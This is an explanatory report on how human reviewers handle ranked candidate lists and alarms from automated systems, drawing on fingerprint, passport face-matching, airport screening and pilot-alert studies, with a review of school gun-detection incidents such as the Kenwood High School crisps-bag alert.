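Their proposal depends on the entries being different in kind. At the depot, "fox", "deer" and "dog" would all lead to the same response, whereas a list of "animal", "worker" and "intruder" requires the operator to decide how to respond. A designer who takes the three highest scores from a model with many detailed labels could easily end up with the first list.

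The fourth flight shows a limit to ranking recommendations. A storm was drifting towards the northern route, and ten of the 30 pilots went south to stay clear of it, accepting three extra minutes and about 2 per cent more fuel. Neither choice was wrong. Ranking the northern route first depends on a judgment about how much safety margin is worth giving up to save three minutes, and the pilot may not realise that this judgment has been made.

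### Three errors with a list of people

Police forces and passport offices use candidate lists to identify people. Software compares a fingerprint or photograph with those in a database and returns the closest ones, usually in order of similarity. A specialist then decides whether any candidate is the right person.

Suppose a thief leaves a fingerprint on the depot's inner door and a database search returns ten candidates. The examiner might choose the first candidate because of its position, although the thief is further down the list. She might reach the thief's print and fail to recognise it as a match. Or the thief might not be in the database, and she might choose another person whose print is the most similar.

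Choosing the wrong person can lead the police to somebody innocent, and failing to recognise the thief lets him go. An examiner can make both errors at once by picking the first entry and rejecting the thief's print below it.

### Moving the true match in fingerprint lists

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of a list affects qualified fingerprint examiners. An AFIS, or automated fingerprint identification system, is the software that searches the fingerprint database. The researchers sent 160 fingerprint marks of medium or low quality to 23 examiners as part of their normal work, without telling them they were in an experiment. This is a strength of the study, because people who know they are being studied may behave more carefully.

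Each mark came with ten or twenty candidates from a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints. In about half of the lists, the researchers placed the true match at the top, near the top, low down or at the bottom. The examiners had to compare the mark with every candidate and call each one a match, a non-match or inconclusive.

| Position of the true match | Examiners missed it |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
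| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. The examiners missed more than a quarter of the true matches at every position in the list, so order can't have been the main cause of the misses.

A candidate's position on the list may still have mattered when examiners worked quickly. They spent longer on a true match at the top than on one further down, and their quicker comparisons were more often wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, doubling the time spent on a true match was associated with a drop in the odds of missing it of about a third if it was lower on the list and about a fifth if it was at the top. One explanation is that examiners expected little from the lower candidates and hurried past some true matches.

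But the researchers didn't control how long examiners took. Examiners may have given up quickly on the prints hardest to match, in which case extra time would not have helped. If they started at the top of the list, they would also have spent some of the extra time there studying the mark. A third experiment with new prints found no overall effect of position on misses. In its statistical model, longer comparisons were associated with more misses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The link between position, speed and missed matches is therefore unsettled.

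Examiners declared a match with the wrong person 49 times in 55,200 comparisons, or 0.09 per cent. This rate understates the risk, because only one person on a list can be the right one and the other comparisons should all end in rejection. Counted by list, the rate was up to 1.3 per cent. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, which suggests a slip with the mouse. Leaving those out gives 12 wrong identifications in 3,680 lists, or about one in 300.

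The wrong identifications were concentrated in the first two positions, whether or not the possible slips are counted. Some occurred when the true match was lower on the same list. Dror and Wertheim take these cases as evidence of bias towards the top, arguing that errors caused by similarity would occur only in lists without the true match.

Wrong identifications clustering near the top of the list aren't convincing evidence that the order influenced the examiner. The software puts the most similar prints first, and an examiner who misses the true match can mistake a close lookalike for it. Her errors would therefore cluster near the top even if she ignored the order.

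A second experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that position no longer reflected similarity. The 31 wrong identifications again clustered near the top, and in ten-candidate lists they were more common when the list was shuffled. The odds of examiners missing a true match were also nearly 50 per cent higher in shuffled lists. However, shuffling also lowered the average score of the true matches, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of order from that of scores. Stretching the range of scores had no clear effect on misses.

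Order could matter more in everyday use than it did in this study. These examiners had to finish every list, but some laboratories let examiners stop once they have found a match. An examiner who wrongly identifies the first candidate and stops never sees the true match in eighth place. The depot's operator, who has only a minute, is also likely to stop early.

### Passport officers and eight faces

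Passport offices use similar lists to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. In Australia, software compares each applicant's photograph with all existing passport photographs, and staff check the closest ones for a match, as *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes. An older photograph of the applicant under a different name suggests fraud.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how accurately people check the lists of possible matches that this software produces. The software searched more than a million real passport photographs for the faces most similar to each applicant's. Each list showed eight faces in random order, and half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant, typically taken six to ten years before. Participants had 18 seconds to choose a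 face or say that the applicant wasn't there.

| Participants | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Passport officers who check such lists in their daily work did no better than people who had never done it. The officers averaged eight years' service, and those with longer service were no more accurate. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50 per cent of the lists, slightly more than the officers, but would never have caught a fraud. Individual officers scored from 20 to 85 per cent.

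The specialist examiners chose the wrong face much less often than everyone else, both when the applicant was on the list and when he wasn't. But when he was on the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as the others. Their skill seems to be noticing that two faces differ, which protects innocent people more than it helps to find the guilty. With only seven examiners, the study can't show whether training produced this skill or people already good at the task had moved into the job.

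In an earlier test, passport officers compared one photograph at a time with the person in front of them. They accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else, and again did no better than students (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*). Comparing a single pair of faces is therefore hard too. The two studies can't show how many errors the list itself added, because their photographs and tasks differed too much.

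In the list experiment, the researchers put the applicant's older photograph on half of the lists, so the software's coverage didn't affect the results. In a separate benchmark with 1.6 million police photographs, the software placed the right person among the top eight about 90 per cent of the time. White and colleagues suggest halving such figures to estimate how well the software and its users do together, which would give 45 per cent here. This is only a rough guide, because the accuracy of about half that they measured includes lists without a match.

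Real matches are much rarer at work than in the experiment. By one estimate, about one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. An officer checks about 60 lists a day, so even if every fraudulent application produced a list with a match, she would see one only about every seven working days. In laboratory tests of identity checks, people became worse at spotting false identities when these were rare, so the officers might miss more matches at work than in the experiment.

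As with the depot's "intruder" alarms, most reported matches would then be false. Suppose an office checks 4,000 lists, ten of which contain a match. If its staff wrongly choose a face on only 5 per cent of the rest, they will make about 200 wrong identifications and at most ten right ones. The office should therefore use an officer's "match" only to start an inquiry.

### Why a large search finds lookalikes

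A search that returns the eight closest faces will return eight even if the right person isn't in the database. In a larger database, the closest strangers will look more like that person. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks as much like the thief as his own old photograph does. The table shows how many such strangers to expect if he isn't in the database.

| People in the database | Expected lookalikes | Chance of at least one |
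|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A list of eight drawn from a million people could consist entirely of lookalikes, but one drawn from 3,000 would probably contain none. This may be one reason the fingerprint examiners made so few wrong identifications.

The passport experiment fits this explanation. In an older study, people made errors on about 30 per cent of lists of ten faces that researchers had picked from much smaller collections. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, so ageing can explain some of the extra errors with the passport lists, but not why people so often chose a face when the applicant wasn't on the list. White and colleagues conclude that the software had found strangers who were easier to confuse with the applicant.

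Another of their results supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Participants judged 52.3 per cent of non-Caucasian applicants correctly and 48.1 per cent of Caucasian ones, although people are usually worse at matching faces from other ethnic groups. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to search for a close lookalike.

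A close resemblance is also weaker evidence when the search is larger. Suppose there is an even chance that the thief is in the database of a million people. The search should find about ten lookalikes and, half of the time, the thief. If the examiner can't tell them apart, each has about a 5 per cent chance (0.5/10.5) of being the thief.

Now suppose the police already had one suspect before they looked at any photograph, because a witness had seen his van, and thought he was equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If his face is just as similar, the probability that he is the thief rises to more than 99.99 per cent, even though the two pairs of photographs could look equally convincing. This is because only one in 100,000 innocent suspects would look that much like the thief.

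Evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance can turn a lead from a search into a strong case. Suppose phone records show that one of the people on the list was near the depot that night, which would be true of only one stranger in 100. The expected number of lookalikes who fit the evidence falls from ten to 0.1, and the probability that this person is the thief rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent.

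The best-known case of an investigative lead becoming a false identification is the FBI's 2004 arrest of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI had searched its database for a fingerprint from the investigation into the Madrid train bombings, and Mayfield was among the candidates. An FBI examiner declared that the print was his, and colleagues who checked the comparison agreed. Spanish police then matched the print to another man, and Mayfield was released.

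The two prints were very similar, which contributed to the error. But Dror and Wertheim point out that the FBI found such a similar print only because its system could search tens of millions of them. They suggest that examiners may still judge similarity as they did before such searches existed, when other evidence usually led to the suspect. An examiner who does this can mistake one of the closest prints in a huge database for proof of who left the mark.

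## What changes when the operator is far from the scene?

A guard at the depot's north fence can settle in seconds a question that the operator thirty kilometres away can't. He can hear whether the rattling comes from bolt cutters or a loose sign, walk round the van that blocks the camera, and recognise the mechanic who always forgets his badge. The operator has only a picture, the centre's records and perhaps some sound. Most of the experiments described so far gave people a picture and asked for a judgment, so they can't show how much the other information at the scene would help.

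### What the link removes and adds

A remote operator loses some detail because the picture has a limited number of pixels. If the depot's camera has a 90-degree view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the picture spans 80 metres at a distance of 40 metres. That leaves 24 pixels per metre, so a person half a metre wide takes up 12 pixels across. If a weak connection forces the system to halve the number of pixels across the picture, the person takes up only six. Compression also removes fine texture, which in a dark picture may be most of what distinguishes a crouching man from a bush.

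Delay matters less for identifying an object than for tracking it. With a two-second delay, a man running at five metres per second is ten metres from where the screen shows him, so an operator who steers the camera towards him keeps aiming at places he has already left.

Local knowledge is mostly knowledge of base rates. The guard may know that thieves have been working the district for a month, while an operator who covers forty sites may not. Suppose the thieves raise the intruders' share of the depot's alarms from 2 to 6 per cent, and the shares of other causes shrink in proportion. Given the warm shape and the unused badge reader from the earlier example, the probability of an intruder then rises from 18 to 40 per cent. An operator who didn't know about the thieves would underestimate it, as would software that still used the old base rates.

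Distance also means that someone other than the operator responds at the scene. If she radios "intruder at the north fence", the guard hears this as fact, even though the chance of an intruder was 18 per cent, and he may treat a worker as a thief. The danger is greater when armed police are responding to an alert from gun-detection software. The operator could instead say "One person-sized shape, no badge used, can't see the hands", which takes a few seconds longer but leaves the guard free to judge for himself.

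### Screening bags from another room

Most research on distant operators relies on simulations or on findings from related jobs. Airport screening is an exception, because some screeners read X-ray images beside the conveyor belt and others do the same work in a separate room. For remote screening, a network pools the images from several machines and sends them to a quieter, office-like room away from the checkpoint (Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications [CASRA], 2024). Airports have screened hold baggage remotely for many years. Remote screening of cabin baggage began to spread in Europe around 2009 (Kuhn, 2017, *Centralised image processing*).

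Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) compared remote and on-site baggage screening in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*. According to CASRA's September 2024 summary, remote screeners detected more prohibited items but took longer over the images. In both settings, detection fell the longer screeners worked, and it fell faster when the task load was high.

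The comparison doesn't show that distance itself improved detection. The remote room was also quieter, no passengers stood waiting in front of the screener, and the remote screeners may have found more because they looked longer. A bag screener also loses very little by working remotely, because the X-ray image holds nearly all the evidence wherever she sits. The depot's operator, by contrast, has lost direct sight of the scene as well as the quiet walk to the fence. The airport result does suggest that people can work well from another room when the picture is good enough.

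The slower pace needn't lengthen the queue for passengers. When images from several lanes go into one pool, a screener who would otherwise be idle can screen the next bag from a busy lane.

European rules limit continuous image reading to 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute break. CASRA (2023) had remote screeners inspect images for up to an hour and concluded that 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if they could stop early when their concentration waned. A monitoring centre might also let its operators stop early, which they usually can't do because the alarms keep coming.

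### Seeing only what the machine selected

Many remote operators see only what software passes on to them, whereas a cabin-baggage screener looks at an image of every bag. In hold-baggage screening, for example, remote screeners see only the images on which an explosives detection system has raised an alarm, so they can dismiss a false alarm but can't find a bomb that the system missed.

If reviewers see only alarms, then

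share of intruders detected = share the software detects × share of those the reviewers confirm.

If software detects 90 per cent of intruders and reviewers confirm 95 per cent of those, together they detect 85.5 per cent, slightly fewer than the software alone. The reviewers remove false alarms, which may well be worth the loss, but a centre that says they catch the intruders the software misses is mistaken.

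Operators with access to every camera may still neglect the views that no alert directs them to. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people played a gunner in a simulated armoured vehicle while also running a robot. Reliable cues to hostile targets improved their gunnery, but they noticed fewer of the neutral figures, which the system didn't cue, probably because they now looked at the gunner's view only when a cue prompted them to.

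Software also selects what the operator sees of each alarm. It chooses which twenty seconds to replay and often draws a box around the part of the picture that triggered the alarm. If a fox triggers the alarm and a man walks through the frame half a minute later, no clip shows him.

Even when the operator sees the right part of the footage, her errors and the software's tend to coincide. Suppose each misreads 10 per cent of intruders. If their errors were unrelated, both would misread 1 per cent of them. Now suppose there is fog on one night in five, and each misreads half of the intruders in fog and none in clear air. Each still has an error rate of 10 per cent, but both misread 5 per cent of intruders (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). A guard at the fence is therefore a better check than a second person looking at the same footage.

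### Two thousand alarms a day

A monitoring centre with 500 cameras, each raising four alarms a day, would have 2,000 alarms to review daily. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 17 hours. Operators working in shifts, with one on duty at a time, could just about keep up and would be busy 69 per cent of the time.

Alarms don't arrive evenly, though, so some have to wait. If they come at random and one operator takes them in order, queueing theory gives the average time before she opens an alarm:

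average wait = *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*)),

where *s* is the time each alarm takes and *ρ* is the share of her time that alarms fill. At 30 seconds per alarm, the average wait is 34 seconds. Now suppose that a candidate list adds ten seconds of reading to every alarm. She is busy 93 per cent of the time, and the average wait rises to 250 seconds, or more than four minutes. The depot's inner door leaves one minute to spare, so the patrol would often come too late however good the list was. A centre that introduces lists may therefore have to hire somebody, or show a single answer when the software is nearly certain.

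On a windy night the fences may raise twice as many alarms, or 167 an hour. Even at the old speed, an operator would need 83 minutes to handle them, so the backlog would grow by 23 minutes of work every hour.

Suppose two of the day's 2,000 alarms are real. The reviewers catch both, but they also wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the other 1,998, which leads to about 20 false call-outs. Review therefore raises the proportion of alarms that are real from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, but roughly nine in ten call-outs are still false.

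Whether 22 visits are acceptable depends on who makes them. At the depot's figures of 200 euros per guard visit and 10,000 per theft, the visits cost 4,400 euros and prevent losses of up to 20,000. A security firm's customers might accept that. Police have other calls to answer and may start putting this centre's calls last.

### When most alarms are false

After many false alarms, people respond to alarms slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested this effect with 122 airport security screeners on a simulated X-ray task. An explosives detection system marked suspicious bags, and the researchers varied its reliability. When the system had a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent and only 30 per cent of its alarms were true, the screeners ignored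 about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

Those were the alarms the screeners most needed, because a screener who can't see the explosive herself has little except the alarm's record to go on. The depot's operator is in the same position whenever the picture is black. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of alarms are true. A rate of one true camera alarm in a thousand is far below that threshold, and so is the 9 per cent that the reviewers confirm. The experiment used professional screeners but did not involve remote work, and it can't show how they would have behaved with alarms as unreliable as the centre's.

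Raising the threshold would produce fewer false alarms but more misses. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is getting on with other work while it is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while misses weaken reliance because an operator who knows that the system misses things has to keep checking the raw picture.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007) measured both effects in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, which simulated flying, while a small display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft. An alert was meant to warn them of any aircraft that would come within three miles, and it was right about three-quarters of the time. In the first experiment, it made ten false alarms and ten misses for every 80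 aircraft. In the second, with a lower threshold, it made 16 false alarms and four misses.

More false alarms slowed some responses by about a second. But the pilots in the second experiment distinguished dangerous aircraft from harmless ones much better. Their score on the standard measure of this ability rose from 1.89 to 3.38, which is like going from about 83 to 95 per cent correct for someone who favours neither answer. They also kept the cursor about 11 per cent closer to its target, presumably because they spent less time checking the traffic display while the alert was silent.

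The gain in accuracy is suspiciously large, since the alert had barely improved. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that responding later gave the pilots more time to see where the aircraft were going, but they admit they can't fully explain the gain. Each experiment used a different group of 12 pilots, so chance differences between the groups may have contributed. About 70 per cent of the alerts in the second experiment were true, and the researchers warn against applying the result to systems in which most alerts are false.

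People also differ in which kind of error affects their performance more. When Chen and Terrence gave gunners unreliable cues, false alarms did more harm to those who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, and misses did more harm to those who rated themselves poor at it. This is probably because people who switch easily between tasks keep checking for themselves and can make up for a miss, while those who switch badly wait for the cue. If a centre sets one threshold for all its operators, that threshold will suit some of them better than others.

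### Alarms that state a likelihood

Designers can use two thresholds instead of one, so that the alarm shows how likely the event is. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots also tried a version with three levels: "conflict", a milder "traffic" warning, and silence. It brought no general benefit. In the first experiment the pilots tracked the cursor about 7 per cent worse with it, and in both experiments it caused some delays when the tracking was difficult.

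The researchers' counts of events may explain this. The table shows the share of aircraft at each level that were actually on course to come too close.

| Alert | Equal errors | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels: alert | 78% | 72% |
| Two levels: silence | 29% | 18% |
| Three levels: "conflict" | 81% | 71% |
| Three levels: "traffic" | 48% | 50% |
| Three levels: silence | 28% | 14% |

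The strongest warning was hardly more reliable than the plain alert it replaced, and the middle one was right only about half the time. The pilots had an extra signal to interpret and learned almost nothing from it. A system that could separate near-certain cases from doubtful ones might have done better, so the experiment is weak evidence against graded alarms in general.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested a similar idea with 131 students who chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half of the students, it also labelled its advice "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which meant it was right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. When the label showed lower confidence, these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice.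 The two effects cancelled out, so they were no more accurate overall than the students without labels.

The same paper reviews an earlier experiment on aircraft icing that had a better result. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting it was a good policy. At 60 per cent, with two options, the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong. A label helps most when it marks a point where the best response changes. For the depot, that point is a 2 per cent chance of an intruder, which a screen that distinguished only "likely" from "very likely" intruders would not mark.

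The paper also notes that graded alarms had helped in experiments where people had a second task. An operator at a monitoring centre always has one, because other alarms are waiting in the queue. Suppose software could place 100 of the day's 2,000 alarms in a top grade, and both alarms caused by intruders were among them. The operator could review that grade first, in 50 minutes spread over the day, and would reach the intruders before the lower-graded alarms. None of these experiments tested such a queue, and an intruder alarm placed in the bottom grade would wait longer for review than before.

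### Why rare events are easy to miss

The sum that gave 20 false responses assumed that the reviewers caught both intruders. Rarity makes that harder. Suppose that an operator can recognise intruders well enough to be right 93 per cent of the time when half of her alarms are real. She still has to decide how much evidence to demand before she confirms one. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for both kinds of alarm, her choice has these effects at the centre:

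| Evidence she demands | Intruders missed | False responses a day | Share of responses that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7% | 134 | 1% |
| More | 25% | 20 | 7% |
| A great deal | 54% | 2 | 32% |

An operator who has closed several hundred harmless alarms in a shift expects the next one to be harmless too, so she needs more evidence to conclude that it isn't and is likely to stop searching sooner. Her behavior gradually shifts toward the lower rows of the table, although her eyesight is equally good in every row.

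Some of that drift is sensible, because the operator should demand more evidence when intruders are rare. At the depot's prices, errors cost about 28,000 euros a day in the first row, 9,000 in the second and 11,000 in the third. But she can easily demand too much evidence, and nothing at the centre corrects her when she does, because the records don't distinguish an intruder she dismissed from a fox.

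In the laboratory tests of identity checks mentioned earlier, people became worse at spotting false identities when these were rare. This is evidence that the effect is real, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is among people who watch cameras for a living. Airports partly remedy the problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often than they otherwise would, and the system can alert them immediately when they miss an inserted one.

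### Several vehicles and a choice of plans

One person controlling unmanned vehicles remotely has to follow several scenes at once, and software often recommends what each vehicle should do. Choosing between these recommendations is much like choosing from a list of candidate assessments.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which participants directed simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. For every mission, the software offered a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three missions out of eight because the software did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent, which participants received in messages. Participants used three displays: one with the plans alone, one that added the reasons for them, and one that also listed uncertainties, such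 as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The first two columns of results below come from rates in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017). The last column combines them for five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
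| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

With the plans alone, people were right only slightly more often than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by always taking the preferred plan. Adding reasons helped them whether the advice was right or wrong, while adding statements of uncertainty helped almost entirely when it was wrong. Neither addition made people slower or increased their workload.

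The students in the 2024 experiment also saw bar charts explaining how the software had scored each vehicle. The charts made them faster and better at accepting right advice, but also more inclined to agree, and they didn't catch any more of the wrong advice. These results may differ from Mercado and colleagues' because the errors came from different sources. In Mercado and colleagues' missions, the participants had a message that the software had ignored, and a note such as "uncertain how fog will affect speed" pointed to a gap they could look into. The students had to notice a missing symbol or a wrong number in a chart, and an explanation built from the software's mistaken calculation can look as complete as a correct one.

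More detail can also undo a benefit. In a convoy simulation that Bhaskara reviews, participants accepted fewer wrong route changes when the software gave its reason, such as dense fog in the area. The advantage disappeared when the software also gave the age of the report. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted, and participants apparently had no good way to use the report's age.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues that is more directly relevant to lists. Participants had to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. One version of the software listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances, without recommending any. The others recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing the top three or naming the best one.

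When the software was right, people did better with recommendations than with a list of facts, and a single best choice helped most. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, including the one that showed the top three choices, but not with the list of facts. The fall was larger when the software was 80 per cent reliable than when it was 60 per cent reliable, presumably because people had less reason to doubt the more reliable software.

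A wrong ranking still misled people when the screen showed several options. An unranked list protected them, much as status information alone limited the harm from a faulty aid in Crocoll and Coury's aircraft experiment. A depot screen that showed "animal 47, worker 26, intruder 18" would also give the operator a ranking, but of causes instead of actions.

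## What has happened when remote reviewers checked machine alerts?

Hundreds of American schools use software that searches camera images for guns and sends suspicious images to a person to check. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that one supplier, Omnilert, has its system in more than 600 schools. In the best-documented failure, armed police detained four students at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025 after the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Reviewers had recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

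Cases like this show how remote review can fail, but not how often, because alerts that a reviewer closes correctly rarely make the news.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice when the software labelled something in his hand as a gun. Omnilert's staff reviewed the image first. A spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun and that they "verified and forwarded" it within seconds, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the alert then went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police, according to The Banner, a local news outlet.

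Only the district's trained safety staff decide whether an alert is valid, and other school staff receive it just for awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The table combines the district's timeline with the dispatch time from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

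| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert reaches school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Some news reports, including the one from CBS, put the cancellation after the search. The district's timeline and the lawsuit both put it before.

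The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The cancellation arrived as another text, and the inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds. But according to the lawsuit, she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, so both messages should already have been on her phone.

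In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer says that she overrode the cancellation. The district says that she didn't know about it. The inspector general's account supports the district on this point, and so does part of the students' case. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* alleges that she sent a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. No court has ruled on the allegations.

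Her message may also have expressed doubt. She wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an Ars Technica article. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", in the district's words. If the second-hand account is right, two people passed on her message, but her doubt never reached the police.

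At least six police cars came. The officers hadn't seen the cancellation, according to the complaint as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. An automatic cancellation notice had gone to everyone who received the alert, including ten people in the officers' own department. But the school officer's call reached the precinct as a new report, and nothing linked it to the closed alert. The inspector general warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

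After the search, the officers looked at the alert image together, and several thought it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The lawsuit alleges that they had the image before they drew their guns but didn't look at it. If so, this resembles the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, in which people don't check contradicting evidence that is easily available. The police say that the officers responded appropriately to the information they had.

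In Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, one of the students' lawyers goes further and says that people let AI replace their judgment. That fits the officers better than the principal. She studied the picture, apparently had doubts and asked the police to look into it. This would have been a cautious choice if the alert had still been open, but she did not have the result of the review.

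The software made the first error at Kenwood, and Omnilert's staff passed it on. If their job was to confirm that the object was a gun, they failed. But Omnilert says its system sends people anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real one is the worst outcome. By that standard, the staff may have been right to forward the picture. The district's reviewers corrected the error in about two minutes, but the handover then failed because the cancelled alert could still start a police response.

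### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes sends possible gun detections to analysts at its own monitoring centre, who have to confirm them before anyone warns the school or the police. Jacobs points out in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the analysts apparently confirmed the clarinet as a gun.

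The principal told parents there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests the student may have held the clarinet like a gun. An analyst who saw that pose in a blurred picture could reasonably have raised the alarm even if she thought a gun was unlikely, just as the depot's operator can be right to send a guard when the most likely cause is an animal. It would then matter whether she told the school "gun" or "possibly a gun, partly hidden", but the published accounts don't make clear which she said.

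Reviewers at the two schools checked alerts at different stages. At Kenwood, the district's staff checked the picture again after the supplier had forwarded it, but the alert had already gone to people who weren't meant to act on it. In Florida, the supplier's analysts reviewed alerts before the school received them, so nobody at the school could act on an alert the analysts had rejected. When the analysts accepted a wrong one, the school went into lockdown. Sending alerts through one group avoids the confusion over cancellations but leaves fewer chances to catch that group's mistakes.

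Alerts get so few checks partly for the sake of speed. Undark reports that the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, takes less than five seconds, which leaves a reviewer a few seconds at most. The Kenwood officials took one to two minutes and correctly identified a bag of crisps. During a shooting, a two-minute check could lead to more deaths, but a 20-second check by a second reviewer would add little to the several minutes police often take to arrive.

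### A gun that no reviewer saw

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed another student and then himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alarm about his pistol.

Omnilert told Undark that the school had cameras at the location, but that the gun never came into view of one running the detection software. The company has since advised schools to turn on detection for every suitable camera. According to a lawsuit described in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, a school district spokesperson instead said that the shooter wasn't close enough for the system to get an accurate reading.

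If the gun was never in view, a better model would not have helped, because the failure lay in where the school had cameras and which of them ran the software. If the gun was in view but too far away, the picture may have held too little detail for any model. At the 24 pixels per metre of the depot's camera, a pistol 20 centimetres long would cover about five pixels, and a better model might help a little with that.

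Either way, nobody received an alert to check. Reviewers who see only what the software selects can't correct an omission error like this one. At ZeroEyes, for example, the monitoring screens stay "absolutely blank" until the software finds a possible gun. As the company says, this protects privacy, since its analysts can't watch students all day.

The injured student who brought the lawsuit claims that Omnilert marketed its product as able to detect firearms "before a shot is fired". He also alleges that after the shooting the company removed words such as "reliably" from its website and added a warning that false alerts made human checking necessary. Reviewers can correct false alerts, but at Antioch the system missed the gun, so they had no alert to check.

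### What the alert figures can show

In Baltimore County, fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to notify the police, according to the inspector general's findings in The Banner. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* notes that the lawsuit uses this figure to claim that more than 99 per cent were false positives. That doesn't follow, because the software could correctly recognise the shape of a toy gun, a stage prop or an on-duty police officer's pistol, and staff would still have no reason to call the police. The share of alerts showing something that looked like a gun could therefore be higher than 1 per cent, though the figure certainly means that reviewers rarely see a real threat.

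The same software looks much more accurate when false alerts are counted per camera. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false alerts a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each would produce a false alert about once every two years. Almost all the alerts can still be false because students with guns are so rare, just as intruders are at the depot.

According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert carried a 90 per cent confidence rating. One wrong alert can't show that the rating is badly calibrated, because one in ten alerts rated 90 per cent should be wrong. But if most of the county's alerts had ratings near 90 per cent, the rating would be useless as a probability that somebody was carrying a gun. It might measure how closely an object resembles the guns in the training pictures, but a principal who reads "90 per cent" on her phone is unlikely to interpret it as a measure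 of resemblance.

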